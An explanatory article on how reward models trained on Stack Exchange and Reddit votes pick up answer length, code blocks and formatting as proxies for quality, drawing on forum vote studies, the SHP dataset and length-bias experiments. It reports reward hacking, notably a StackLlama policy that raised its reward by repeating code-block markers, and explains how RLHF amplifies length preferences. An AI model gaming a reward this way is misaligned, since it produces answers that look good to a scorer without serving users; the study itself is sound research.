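# Length, formatting and thoroughness as learned proxies in reward models trained on forum votes

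## How forum votes become training data for a reward model

To build a chat assistant, developers usually train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The result is a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to push it towards the kind of answer people prefer. People can't rate every answer that this model, called the policy, produces during RLHF, so a second model, the reward model (some papers call it a preference model), rates them instead. It takes a question and an answer and outputs one number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to answers people preferred than to answers they passed over.

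Many developers pay annotators for the preferences used to train a reward model. Others use votes from forums, chiefly Reddit and Stack Exchange (the network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programmers' site Stack Overflow), where readers have already marked some answers as better than others. But votes don't record why readers preferred an answer. If popular answers also tend to be long, or full of lists and links, a reward model can fit the votes fairly well by giving those features high scores, whatever the voters actually liked. Training a policy against that reward model then rewards long answers full of lists and links.

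### Why developers use votes

Paid preference data is expensive and slow to arrive, so teams without the budget for it have to find another source. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks and much of the early batches thrown away. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

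Forum votes are free and plentiful. Hugging Face's tutorial *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes a Stack Exchange dataset with over 10 million examples. The accompanying blog post, *StackLlama*, says Hugging Face chose the dataset because human feedback is complex and expensive to gather, while Stack Exchange answers already come with a vote count and a mark on the one the asker accepted. Stability AI also used 348,718 preferences from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit votes, for its released chatbot StableVicuna. That is more than twice the 160,800 human labels it took from Anthropic's dataset of judgements on AI assistants.

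Lambert reports a common assumption in the field that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. In forum data, people wrote both answers in each pair, often years earlier, but the reward model must score machine-written text. Whatever it learned about the difference between popular and unpopular forum posts has to carry over to that text.

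### From two answers to a score

Each training example is a preference pair: a question, two answers, and a label for the preferred answer. In forum data, votes determine the label. A reward model trained on these labels is "vote-trained".

To build the reward model, a developer typically takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that reads its internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs a number, the score $r$. The scores connect to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between two items. As Lambert sets it out, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

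$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training then adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{worse}} - r_{\text{better}}}\right)$$

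The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair of answers is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when the reward model gives both the same score. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores the other answer 1 point higher.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Anything the two answers share, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels out, and the model can lower its loss only through features on which the answers differ. Two answers to the same question nearly always differ in length, so length is available as a clue in almost every pair, unlike a factual error, which the model can spot only if it has learned about the subject.

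### The first large vote datasets

The AI company Anthropic made early large-scale use of forum votes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted to get more out of small, expensive sets of human judgements, so they first trained the preference model on millions of public pairs and then fine-tuned it on those judgements. They built three datasets for the first stage.

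| Source | What makes one text "better" | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Higher score from votes and acceptance | 5.8 million | 59,000 |
| Reddit | More upvotes on the final comment | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| Wikipedia | The page after an editor reverted suspected vandalism | 1.4 million | 14,000 |

Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the combined data. The Wikipedia pairs involve no votes. For Reddit, Askell and colleagues paired comment threads under the same post that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They excluded deleted comments and bots, and kept only the subreddits they believed had the best data. These included AskHistorians, explainlikeimfive, Showerthoughts and mildlyinteresting, so voters were rewarding rather different things.

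Stack Exchange needed a more elaborate rule, because an answer there can earn both votes and the asker's acceptance. Each answer got the score

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with a flat $-1$ for answers whose vote total was negative. Two answers to the same question could form a pair only if their scores differed.

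Because of the logarithm, ratios of votes matter more than raw gaps. An answer with 1 upvote scores 1, and an answer with 100 scores 7. Rounding makes the boundaries somewhat arbitrary. Answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3 and so can't form a pair, while answers with 10 and 11 upvotes score 3 and 4 and can. Acceptance adds one point, roughly the same as doubling the votes. Once two answers form a pair, the loss above depends on which one scored higher, but not on by how much.

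Askell and colleagues found that the practice stage helped more if they first converted each pair into two simpler comparisons. If A beat B, the text of A with the word "good" in front should score higher than the same text with "bad" in front, and the reverse for B. On average, this raised accuracy by 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and by 2 points after 5,000. They reasoned that a model that has learned one forum's ranking of answers may have to unlearn it for the next task. The two texts in each converted comparison are the same length, so the model can't pick the right one by length alone, though it could still learn that "good" belongs in front of long texts.

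When Askell and colleagues trained on preferences alone, the practice stage helped with very little fine-tuning data but hurt with more. Adding a second objective, predicting the text of the better sample word by word, fixed this. They suspected that preference training alone tends to pick up "trivial" features that don't generalise, such as the length of the text and the frequency of particular words. This was a guess, and they reported no measurement of length with it, but it is an early statement of the worry from the people who had just built the data.

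### Different rules, different labels

Later projects turned votes into pairs in other ways. The dataset card of Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* describes pairs in which one answer "was rated better" than the other, with at most ten pairs for each question. Some questions have dozens of answers, and without the cap, a question with 30 answers could supply up to 435 pairs. In a tutorial, Hugging Face trained a reward model on 100,000 of these pairs and tested it on 50,000 others.

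*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) was stricter about close votes. It kept only Stack Exchange posts where one answer led another by at least 30% in upvotes, which left 905,000 posts. It also used the size of the lead in training, setting the margin for each pair to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes. The margin is 1 when one answer has ten times the votes of the other, and 0.11 when it has 30% more.

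*WorldPM* (2025), by contrast, makes a pair from any two responses with different scores, where the score is upvotes minus downvotes and acceptance counts as one extra upvote. To check whether narrow wins were too noisy to use, *WorldPM* sorted pairs into groups with leads of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more, and found similar results from each group on several benchmarks. This is decent evidence that narrow wins are usable as training data, but weaker evidence that a one-vote lead reflects a real difference in quality, since a model could be learning the same surface features from every group.

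The choice of scoring rule can reverse a label. For example, an accepted answer might have 25 upvotes and a rival 30, with no downvotes on either. Under the rule of Askell and colleagues, the accepted answer scores higher, by 6 to 5. Under the *WorldPM* rule, the rival wins by 30 to 26. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, the rival's 20% lead misses the threshold, so the question would drop out of the data if it had no other answers.

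None of these rules can remove what was never a judgement of quality in the first place. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which uses Stack Overflow answers among other material, treats acceptance and votes as separate signals: acceptance is the verdict of the one person who asked, and votes are the verdict of the community. It also points out that both pile up on earlier answers simply because those answers have been there longer. An answer can win a pair by being first. (The Stanford dataset of Reddit votes uses timestamps to guard against this.)

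### Learned proxies, and three separate questions

A learned proxy is a feature, such as length, that a reward model uses in place of the quality it was meant to measure. A feature that is common in highly ranked human answers can become a bad target when a policy is trained to maximize the reward. *StackLlama* reports an example from Stack Exchange, where answers with code blocks usually rank higher than answers without, and the reward model learned this pattern. In some training runs the reward suddenly jumped, and the developers found that the policy was mostly repeating the mark that opens a code block, though they saw this fairly rarely.

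Length is harder to judge, because a longer answer often does contain more. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF, grant that length may be a legitimate thing to reward when it goes with informativeness. Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together three questions that need different evidence:

- Do voters favour longer answers? The labels alone can answer this. One counts how often the longer answer in a pair won. Singhal and colleagues did so for a set of Stack Exchange pairs and found a slight imbalance towards the longer answer.
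- Does the reward model favour longer answers more than the voters did? For this one needs the model's scores as well, ideally on the same pairs.
- Does the policy then write longer answers? Here one has to compare what it writes before and after training.

A small example shows how the first two come apart. Suppose the longer answer wins in 60% of pairs, and suppose length is the only feature the reward model can use. It will score the longer answer higher by some fixed gap $d$. Its average loss is

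$$0.6 \ln(1 + e^{-d}) + 0.4 \ln(1 + e^{d})$$

which is smallest when the predicted probability matches the observed one, that is, when $1/(1 + e^{-d}) = 0.6$. So $d = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. At this gap the average loss is 0.673, against 0.693 for a model that ignores length. A bigger gap makes things worse again: at $d = 2$ the loss is 0.93, because the model pays heavily for the 40% of pairs where the shorter answer won. The loss does push a model to use length, then, but only as far as the labels support.

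To compare a model with its labels, it helps to have a measure that works for both. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. For each pair, put the two answers in random order and ask whether the first is longer and whether the first is preferred. (Without the shuffle, a dataset that always lists the winner first would answer "yes" to the second question every time, and there would be nothing to correlate.) With a 60% win rate for longer answers and no ties in length, the pairs fall out like this:

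| | First answer preferred | Second answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| First answer longer | 30% | 20% |
| Second answer longer | 20% | 30% |

Phi is then $(0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.2)/0.25 = 0.2$. In general it is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. If a reward model trained on these labels gives the higher score to the longer answer in 75% of pairs, its phi is 0.5. Its choices correlate more strongly with length than the labels do, and in that sense it relies on length more than the voters did.

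A high phi doesn't prove that the model's score gap is too large, however. In the example where length is the only usable feature, the best-fitting model has a gap of 0.41 and correctly gives the longer answer a 60% probability of winning. Yet it scores the longer answer higher in every pair, so the phi of its choices is 1. Turning a slight lean into a yes-or-no choice exaggerates it. To test whether the gap is too large, one would check whether the model's predicted probabilities for longer answers exceed the rate at which longer answers win.

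### How the policy comes in

In each round of training against a reward model, the policy writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a penalty, the policy tends to end up writing gibberish that happens to score well, so developers subtract one that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. This penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

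The size of $\beta$ decides how far a small preference in the reward model can go. Lambert derives the policy that would be best under this trade-off:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one answer scores $d$ points more than another, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of writing it by $e^{d/\beta}$. Suppose the gap is 0.41, as in the example, and the SFT model is equally likely to write the longer or the shorter answer. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of writing the higher-scoring answer become 1.5 to 1, which matches the voters' 60%. But Singhal and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$ in their main experiments, which makes the odds about 25,000 to 1. They also tried a stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.12$, which still makes the odds about 29 to 1.

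These figures mean that a reward model can reproduce the voters' mild preference for longer answers exactly and still give a policy a strong incentive to write long answers. They are not a forecast, because real training stops well short of the ideal assumed here and a real reward model responds to much besides length.

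## What voters on question-and-answer forums reward

Researchers studied forum votes for years before anyone trained a reward model on them. Sites wanted to spot good answers early, so researchers often tried to predict the winning answer from surface features such as length, links, code and reading level. Some of these studies predict votes and others predict which answer the asker accepts, two outcomes that overlap only partly. *ColdRoute* (2018), a study of how to send new questions to suitable experts, reports that about 70% of best answers on Stack Exchange sites are also the top-voted answer to their question.

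### Length, code, links and readability

Gkotsis, Pedrinaci and Domingue (2015), in *Leveraging Textual Features for Best Answer Prediction in Community-based Question Answering*, studied more than 8 million answers to 4 million questions on 21 Stack Exchange sites. On average, accepted answers were longer than other answers and had longer words and sentences. A classifier trained on these measurements had a precision (the share of its picks that were right) of only 58%. Precision rose to 81% when they replaced each measurement with its rank among the answers to the same question, so that a 200-word answer would rank high for length among 50-word answers but low among 400-word ones.

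Absolute length is a poor guide because sites and questions differ so much. In the data behind *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, answers on the mathematics site were about a third longer than those on Stack Overflow but averaged 5.1 upvotes against 9.5, probably more because the sites' audiences differ in size than because voters dislike long answers. Preference pairs remove differences between sites and questions much as ranking does. The 81% doesn't measure length alone, because the ranks cover several language features and also depend on how many rivals an answer has, since only an answer with at least four rivals can rank fifth.

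Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues came closest to testing whether length still matters when other things are equal. In *The myopia of crowds*, they fitted regressions to votes and acceptances on 250 Stack Exchange communities from 2009 to 2014, with about 28 million votes on the technical sites alone. Their twelve features included an answer's position on the page, its current score, its age, its author's reputation, its links, a readability score, its number of words, and its share of all the words written in reply to the question. Page position and word share had the largest weights. Links, readability and reputation mattered little, and the raw number of words had a slightly negative weight.

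Voters seem to favour an answer that is long relative to its rivals, rather than long in itself. If every answer to a question doubled in length, each would keep the same share of the words, and on this model none would gain. Word share may also matter less than its weight suggests. When Burghardt and colleagues removed word share from the model, it predicted votes on technical sites almost as well as before, perhaps because word count and page position carried some of the same information.

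On programming sites, code counts for more than prose. Omondiagbe, Licorish and MacDonell (2019), in *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers*, took 249,588 answers from Stack Overflow and trained two models, a random forest and a neural network, to tell which ones the askers had accepted. These were the weights for some of the features:

| Feature | Random forest | Neural network |
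|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | 0.234 | 0.153 |
| Delay before the answer | 0.162 | 0.152 |
| Author's reputation | 0.143 | 0.149 |
| Number of sentences | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| Number of links | 0.044 | 0.021 |

Omondiagbe and colleagues dropped word count because it was closely correlated with sentence count (0.82), so sentence count serves as the proxy for the length of the prose. Their models reached about 71% accuracy. Always guessing "not accepted" would be right for nearly 65% of the answers in the original data, so these features leave a lot unexplained.

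Links are slightly more strongly associated with votes when other features aren't controlled for. *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports small but consistent positive correlations between an explanation's usefulness and its links, code blocks and length, and a moderate correlation with its author's reputation. *WorldPM* also found a positive but weak relation between length and upvotes across Stack Exchange. Good answers may tend to include links, which would explain why links correlate with votes but the association weakens in a regression with many other features.

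The best-controlled evidence from Reddit covers posts rather than answers, which may work differently. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's reputation, the timing and the community. A one-standard-deviation increase in readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40%. On Stack Exchange, readability played a negligible role. The difference could come from the site, the kind of text or how each team measured readability.

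Findings on length are also mixed. Omondiagbe and colleagues cite one study of Yahoo's question-and-answer site in which length was the dominant predictor of quality, and another in which length did not correlate with being the best answer. The relationship may also be nonlinear. *A deep learning approach for predicting the quality of online health expert* (2016) sorted answers from a health service into ten groups by length, and the share of high-quality answers rose with length at first and then fell. Those answers were labeled for quality, not voted on, but if votes follow a similar curve, fitting a straight line could show a weak positive effect and hide the fact that very long answers do badly.

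### How length can get credit for other things

Even a reliable correlation between answer length and votes wouldn't show that readers wanted longer answers, because timing, reputation, visibility and effort can all create or hide such a correlation.

Early answers get a head start and are also likely to be short, so the head start could easily hide a preference for length rather than create one. Burghardt and colleagues found that the order in which answers arrived mattered only a little once they accounted for page position. Omondiagbe and colleagues were surprised to find that accepted answers tended to come later, and suggest that askers often have to wait for somebody who knows the subject.

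**Reputation.** Well-known authors may get votes for their names. Suppose that a well-known author beats an unknown one 70% of the time whatever either of them writes, and that the well-known author's answer is the longer one in 80% of these pairs. The longer answer then wins

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$$

of the pairs, though no voter paid any attention to length.

It is hard to measure how much an author's reputation affects votes, because people with good reputations often do write better answers. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that affects votes on the current answer only through reputation. They used the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered. Answering a popular question earns more points, but it shouldn't make the author's next answer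 any better. On three Stack Exchange sites (English, mathematics and Super User, a site about computers), the effect of an author's reputation score was small. The effect of gold badges, which are rare and displayed next to the answer, was 1.6 to 2.2 times the estimate from an ordinary regression.

A cruder way to control for reputation is to compare each author's long comments with their short ones. *Should you write longer comments?*, an informal discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes such a check of ten users. All ten got higher average ratings for comments above 1,000 characters than for shorter ones. Reputation alone can't explain that, although readers may be more willing to read a long comment from someone they trust. Another participant thought the long comments were more insightful.

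Stack Exchange lists the highest-scoring answers first by default, so answers that get early votes move up the page, where they are more visible and get more votes. In August 2009 the site began ordering answers with equal scores randomly instead of oldest first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that even a slightly higher position could make people up to 30% more likely to choose an answer.

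Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman also ran a controlled experiment in which about 500 paid workers chose the best of two or eight real answers from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. Some workers saw the answers in random order with no scores. Others saw them ranked by made-up scores. Workers who saw eight answers with fake scores chose one from the top half 68% of the time, even though the order had nothing to do with quality. But the text still mattered a lot. Averaged over positions, answers that were popular in one condition tended to be popular in the other, with a correlation of 0.80 for eight answers and 0.67 for two.

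Voters can also see which answer the asker accepted. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, though its text was the same, so some of the agreement between votes and acceptance is circular. In a 2016 preprint of the same study, they reported a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance. This is compatible with the 70% overlap in *ColdRoute*, because a correlation that pools popular and obscure questions can be low even when the accepted answer usually has the highest score in its own thread.

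Reddit also has problems with visibility. Dev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged 400 pairs of Reddit images without seeing votes or rankings, and Reddit scores did not predict their preferences very well.

**Effort.** Someone who spends an hour on an answer will usually write more, check more facts and cover more of the question. Readers who reward that care therefore also reward length. Effort is the hardest of the four to deal with because the data doesn't record it.

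| Study | Timing | Reputation | Visibility | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gkotsis and colleagues | In some models | In some models | Score, in one model | Mixed with other language features |
| Burghardt and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Position and score | Word count and word share |
| Omondiagbe and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Score only | Sentences and code |
| Dev and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Position and early votes | Not included |

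None of these four studies measures effort, but Burghardt and colleagues argue indirectly that voters use length as a shortcut. The weight on word share grew as the number of answers on the page rose from 2 to 20, except on the boards where users discuss the sites themselves. If word share were merely a sign of quality, they argue, its weight wouldn't have to depend on the number of other answers. Tired readers who vote for whichever answer takes up the most space on the screen would produce this pattern.

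This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. As the researchers acknowledge, questions with twenty answers differ from questions with two, and people who vote late may differ from people who vote early. A long answer in a crowded thread might also be the one that combines points from the others. And the 2016 preprint summarises an earlier study of Yahoo! Answers in which the preference for longer answers weakened as the number of answers grew. Settling the matter would require showing randomly chosen voters the same content at different lengths.

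### Where votes and experts part

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of answers to questions from two subreddits, Explain Like I'm Five and AskHistorians. In 65 of the pairs, Reddit users had written both answers, and one had many more upvotes than the other. The experts preferred the more popular answer in these pairs 62.4% of the time, averaged over the fields. The figure was 80% in history, 76.7% in biology, 50% in physics and 40% in technology.

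Each field had at most ten such pairs, so the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. The overall figure is only just distinguishable from what a coin toss would give. Experts who judged the same pair agreed with each other about 80% of the time, so perfect agreement with them was impossible.

On a larger set of 129 answer pairs, some of which included an answer written by GPT-3, the length heuristic (always choose the longer answer) matched the experts' choices 68% of the time. On a separate set of answers judged by non-expert crowdworkers, it matched their choices only 52% to 57% of the time. The heuristic thus fit the experts better than the crowdworkers, which suggests that the preference for long answers does not come from careless reading.

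A possible explanation comes from the written justifications that Xu and colleagues analysed, 50 from each group. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was decisive for experts in 12 cases and for crowdworkers in 6, while crowdworkers more often wanted concise answers. An answer that covers every part of a question tends to be longer, and noticing what a shorter one has left out takes some knowledge of the subject.

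Many forum voters are probably closer to paid crowdworkers than to experts in how well they can judge an answer. People go to Explain Like I'm Five to read about things they don't understand. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), annotators, mostly computer science graduate students, compared answers to questions from that subreddit. They took about two minutes per pair and reported that they often didn't know enough about the topic to tell whether an answer was correct. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes per question.

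Voters may not have many outright errors to catch. *ELI5* (2019) is a dataset of 272,000 questions from the Explain Like I'm Five subreddit, with the top-voted answer to each as the reference. In a human evaluation, evaluators judged 94.5% of the human answers correct. When both answers in a pair are broadly right, voters have to choose between them on other grounds, such as clarity, completeness or charm.

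Testing whether voters overvalue length would require expert verdicts on many pairs where the longer answer won the vote and many where it lost. Sixty-five pairs are too few to split into those two groups.

### What a perfect imitator of voters would learn

A reward model that predicted forum votes as well as possible from the text alone would have no access to badges, page order or early scores, so it couldn't adjust for them as the regressions do. It would learn the raw association between text and votes, including any part that comes from reputation or visibility. In the example with the well-known author, if nothing else in the text hinted at who wrote it, the model would score the longer answer higher and would be right 62% of the time.

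A reward model that imitates these voters would therefore probably learn a modest preference for the longer of two answers and, on programming sites, a stronger preference for answers with a lot of code. Voters seem to favor answers that are long relative to their rivals, as measured by word share, but the model scores each answer separately. It would have to learn something like "long for a question of this kind" instead. Nobody on a forum gains if everyone writes more, but a policy trained against this model can raise its score by writing more.

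A reward model trained on these votes would give links a small bonus at most. A link may matter more when it supports a claim, but none of these studies separates supporting links from other links. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* does report, however, that a model trained on upvotes alone can undervalue answers grounded in evidence.

None of the four studies in the table counts bullet points or numbered steps, so they don't show whether voters like or dislike lists. If a reward model trained on forum votes favours lists, researchers can check whether it learned this from the voters by counting the lists in its training pairs.

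## Reddit votes: how much of the preference label can be read from length

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Stability AI used for StableVicuna, holds 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask questions. Each pair consists of two top-level comments on the same post. Engineering, cooking and baking together supply about 42% of the pairs, while AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations, supplies less than 1%.

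A Reddit score is 1 plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. To build SHP, Stanford took posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2, and left out comments by moderators, deleted users and the original poster. The dataset therefore excludes comments that voters disliked, and a typical pair compares an acceptable answer with a more popular one.

### What the timestamp rule removes, and what it leaves

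To stop early comments from winning through their head start, SHP includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score went up no earlier than the other. (One line of the dataset card has this backwards, but the card's introduction and its data fields both match the rule as given here.)

Suppose a question gets a 40-word comment at 9:10 and a 200-word comment at 11:00.

| Score of the 40-word comment (9:10) | Score of the 200-word comment (11:00) | What happens to the pair |
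|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | SHP leaves it out, because the early comment had almost two extra hours to collect votes |
| 12 | 30 | SHP includes it and labels the long comment as preferred |

The rule ensures, as Stanford wanted, that no comment in SHP wins because of a head start. But in this example it also excludes the case where the short comment won. Long comments take time to write, so the later comment in a pair is probably longer more often than not. If so, keeping only the pairs that the later comment won will bias the labels towards length, even if voters don't care about length.

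Suppose the longer comment comes later in 60% of all pairs and voters ignore both length and timing. In the full data, the longer comment wins half the time. After filtering, the later comment wins every remaining pair, so the longer comment wins 60% of them solely because of the filter. Measuring the actual size of this effect would require the pairs that the filter removed, which SHP doesn't include.

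The rule also doesn't correct for effort or for voters who copy each other. Reddit displays scores, and Stanford acknowledges that a high score attracts more upvotes, so the labels may differ from what people would choose independently.

### What the dataset and model cards warn about

Stanford also warns in SHP's dataset card that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. It adds that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one and that most comments cite no sources. The card doesn't list length among the biases.

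Stanford also trained two reward models, called SteamSHP, on these votes. According to its model card, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, the smaller one was trained on SHP and HH-helpful, the part of Anthropic's dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers from an AI assistant. From SHP, the developers used only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and at most five pairs per post. The model picks the preferred answer in 72.0% of test pairs, ranging from 66.6% for baking to 82.3% for social science. The card includes warnings about misinformation, unrepresentative voters and flattery, but it doesn't mention length either.

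The way the text is prepared limits what these models can learn about formatting. When Stanford prepared SHP, it kept the visible text of each hyperlink but deleted the address, unless the commenter had typed the address out, so a reward model trained on SHP can't recognise most links. SteamSHP also needs its input without line breaks, so a bulleted list becomes a run of text with stray dashes. Differences in length remain, except among the longest inputs. About 10% of the test pairs exceeded the model's input limit, and Stanford NLP left them out of the evaluation.

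### Measuring length in bits

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, measured how much of SHP's label a model can work out from length. They used a quantity called usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $X$ is some input, such as the two answers, and $\mathcal V$ is a family of models. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label under the best model in the family with no input, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty under the best model with $X$. Both are averages of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Usable information is the number of bits by which the input reduces this uncertainty.

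If either answer is equally likely to be preferred, a model with no input can do no better than assign each a 50% chance, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time. A model whose only input is which answer is longer does best by giving that answer a 60% chance. Its average uncertainty falls to 0.971 bits, so length carries 0.029 bits of usable information, compared with the full bit gained by a model that always predicts the preferred answer with certainty.

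Usable information also depends on the model family. A text might settle the question for an expert but carry no usable information for a model too weak to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues trained T5-base, a fairly small language model, with and without each input and measured its uncertainty on held-out pairs.

They defined length as the difference in word count between the two answers. To remove that difference while keeping the text, they repeated the shorter answer until it was as long as the other. In some tests they also gave the model one input first and measured how much information a second one added. They treated anything under 0.01 bits as zero.

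| Test | What the model gets | What it already has | SHP | HH-helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text predict the label? | Both answers | Nothing | 0.117 | Not given |
| Does length alone predict it? | Length difference | Nothing | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Does the text add anything to length? | Both answers | Length difference | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Does the text still predict it at equal length? | Padded answers | Nothing | 0.031 | Not given |
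| Does some information lie only in relative length? | Both answers | Padded answers | 0.073 | Not given |

Every value is above the threshold, so the answer to each question is yes. Length helps predict the Reddit label, and the text adds about as much information again. The text also predicts the label when both answers have the same number of words, but it gives less information than when their lengths differ.

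The difference in word count gives T5-base 0.066 bits of information about the preference label, about as much as a rule that is right 65% of the time. The full text of both answers gives it 0.117 bits, which corresponds to about 70% accuracy, so the word-count difference alone provides more than half as much information as the full text. The 0.01-bit threshold corresponds to about 56% accuracy.

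Some of the 0.066 bits may come from the timestamp rule. In the example where voters ignored length and the rule alone made the longer comment win 60% of pairs, length would carry 0.029 bits, almost half the measured value. That example is invented, so it can't be used to estimate the true share, but it shows that the measurement could be this large even if the voters' own preference for length were much weaker.

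The values are also not accurate to three decimal places. Since the padded answers contain nothing that isn't in the originals, the last two rows for SHP should add up to at least the 0.117 bits in the first row, but they add up to 0.104. An error of about 0.01 bits is as large as the threshold, though small compared with 0.066.

The padding also makes the shorter answer recognizable, because its text starts again from the beginning. If a model learned to spot this, some of the 0.031 bits at "equal length" would really be information about length. But the repeated text may also make it harder for a small model to use the information in the words. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

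#### Reddit voters and paid crowdworkers

Length carries less information about the preference label in HH-helpful, at 0.037 bits, which corresponds to a rule that is right about 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length artifact is more common in web data than in crowdsourced data. This is a fair description of the two datasets, but it doesn't show that Reddit users care more about length than crowdworkers do. Language models wrote the HH-helpful answers, and two of their replies may differ less in length than two of the human-written Reddit comments in SHP. HH-helpful also lacks SHP's timestamp rule, which could favour long answers that took more time to write.

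Zhang and colleagues tested one other surface feature on SHP, the rarity of an answer's words. It carried only 0.006 bits of information across the whole dataset, but it passed the threshold in a few specialised subreddits such as askscience.

#### Removing the lopsided pairs

For the most useful experiment in *Data Checklist*, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained it once on 199,000 SHP pairs and once on the 110,000 that remained after they dropped every pair in which one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

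The trained model's average answer fell from 108.8 words to 56.6, while the share of test pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other fell by only 0.11%. The lopsided pairs, which made up 45% of the data, seem to have added a lot of the length but contributed very little to the model's ability to predict votes.

This is better evidence than a correlation because Zhang and colleagues changed the training data and observed the result. But the smaller dataset also meant less training, and they didn't compare it with 110,000 randomly chosen pairs. Some of the drop in length could be because the model changed less during training.

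### What length stands in for

If word count predicts votes, voters may like long answers, or they may like something long answers tend to have. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) reproduces a thread from SHP that shows how hard it can be to tell which. Someone asks why recipes contain so much sugar. The top comment, with 101 votes, explains in more than 100 words how sugar balances the richness of a cheesecake. In the runner-up, with 15 votes, the commenter says in 18 words that they always halve the sugar. The top comment is several times longer, but it's also the only one of the four comments shown that explains why recipes use so much sugar.

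Cho and colleagues reproduce another thread, in which someone asks why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. A 16-word comment telling the reader to look up the human homunculus got 21 votes, while a comment of about 100 words that gave an explanation got 9. They describe the shorter comment as less clear but engaging.

#### Desirability and information mass

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting the quality of an answer into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. It usually grows with length. On this view, length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information.

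The test of the split used answers that GPT-4 both wrote and judged. An answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than not. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers that GPT-4 wrote under an instruction to be detailed beat the originals, and concise ones lost badly. Human judges ranked these versions the same way, preferring the detailed version to the original 61.6% of the time and the concise version to the original only 10.8% of the time.

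Longer answers didn't always win more often. Answers averaging 708 words beat the standard reference answer 71.2% of the time, but answers averaging 913 words beat it 67.0% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

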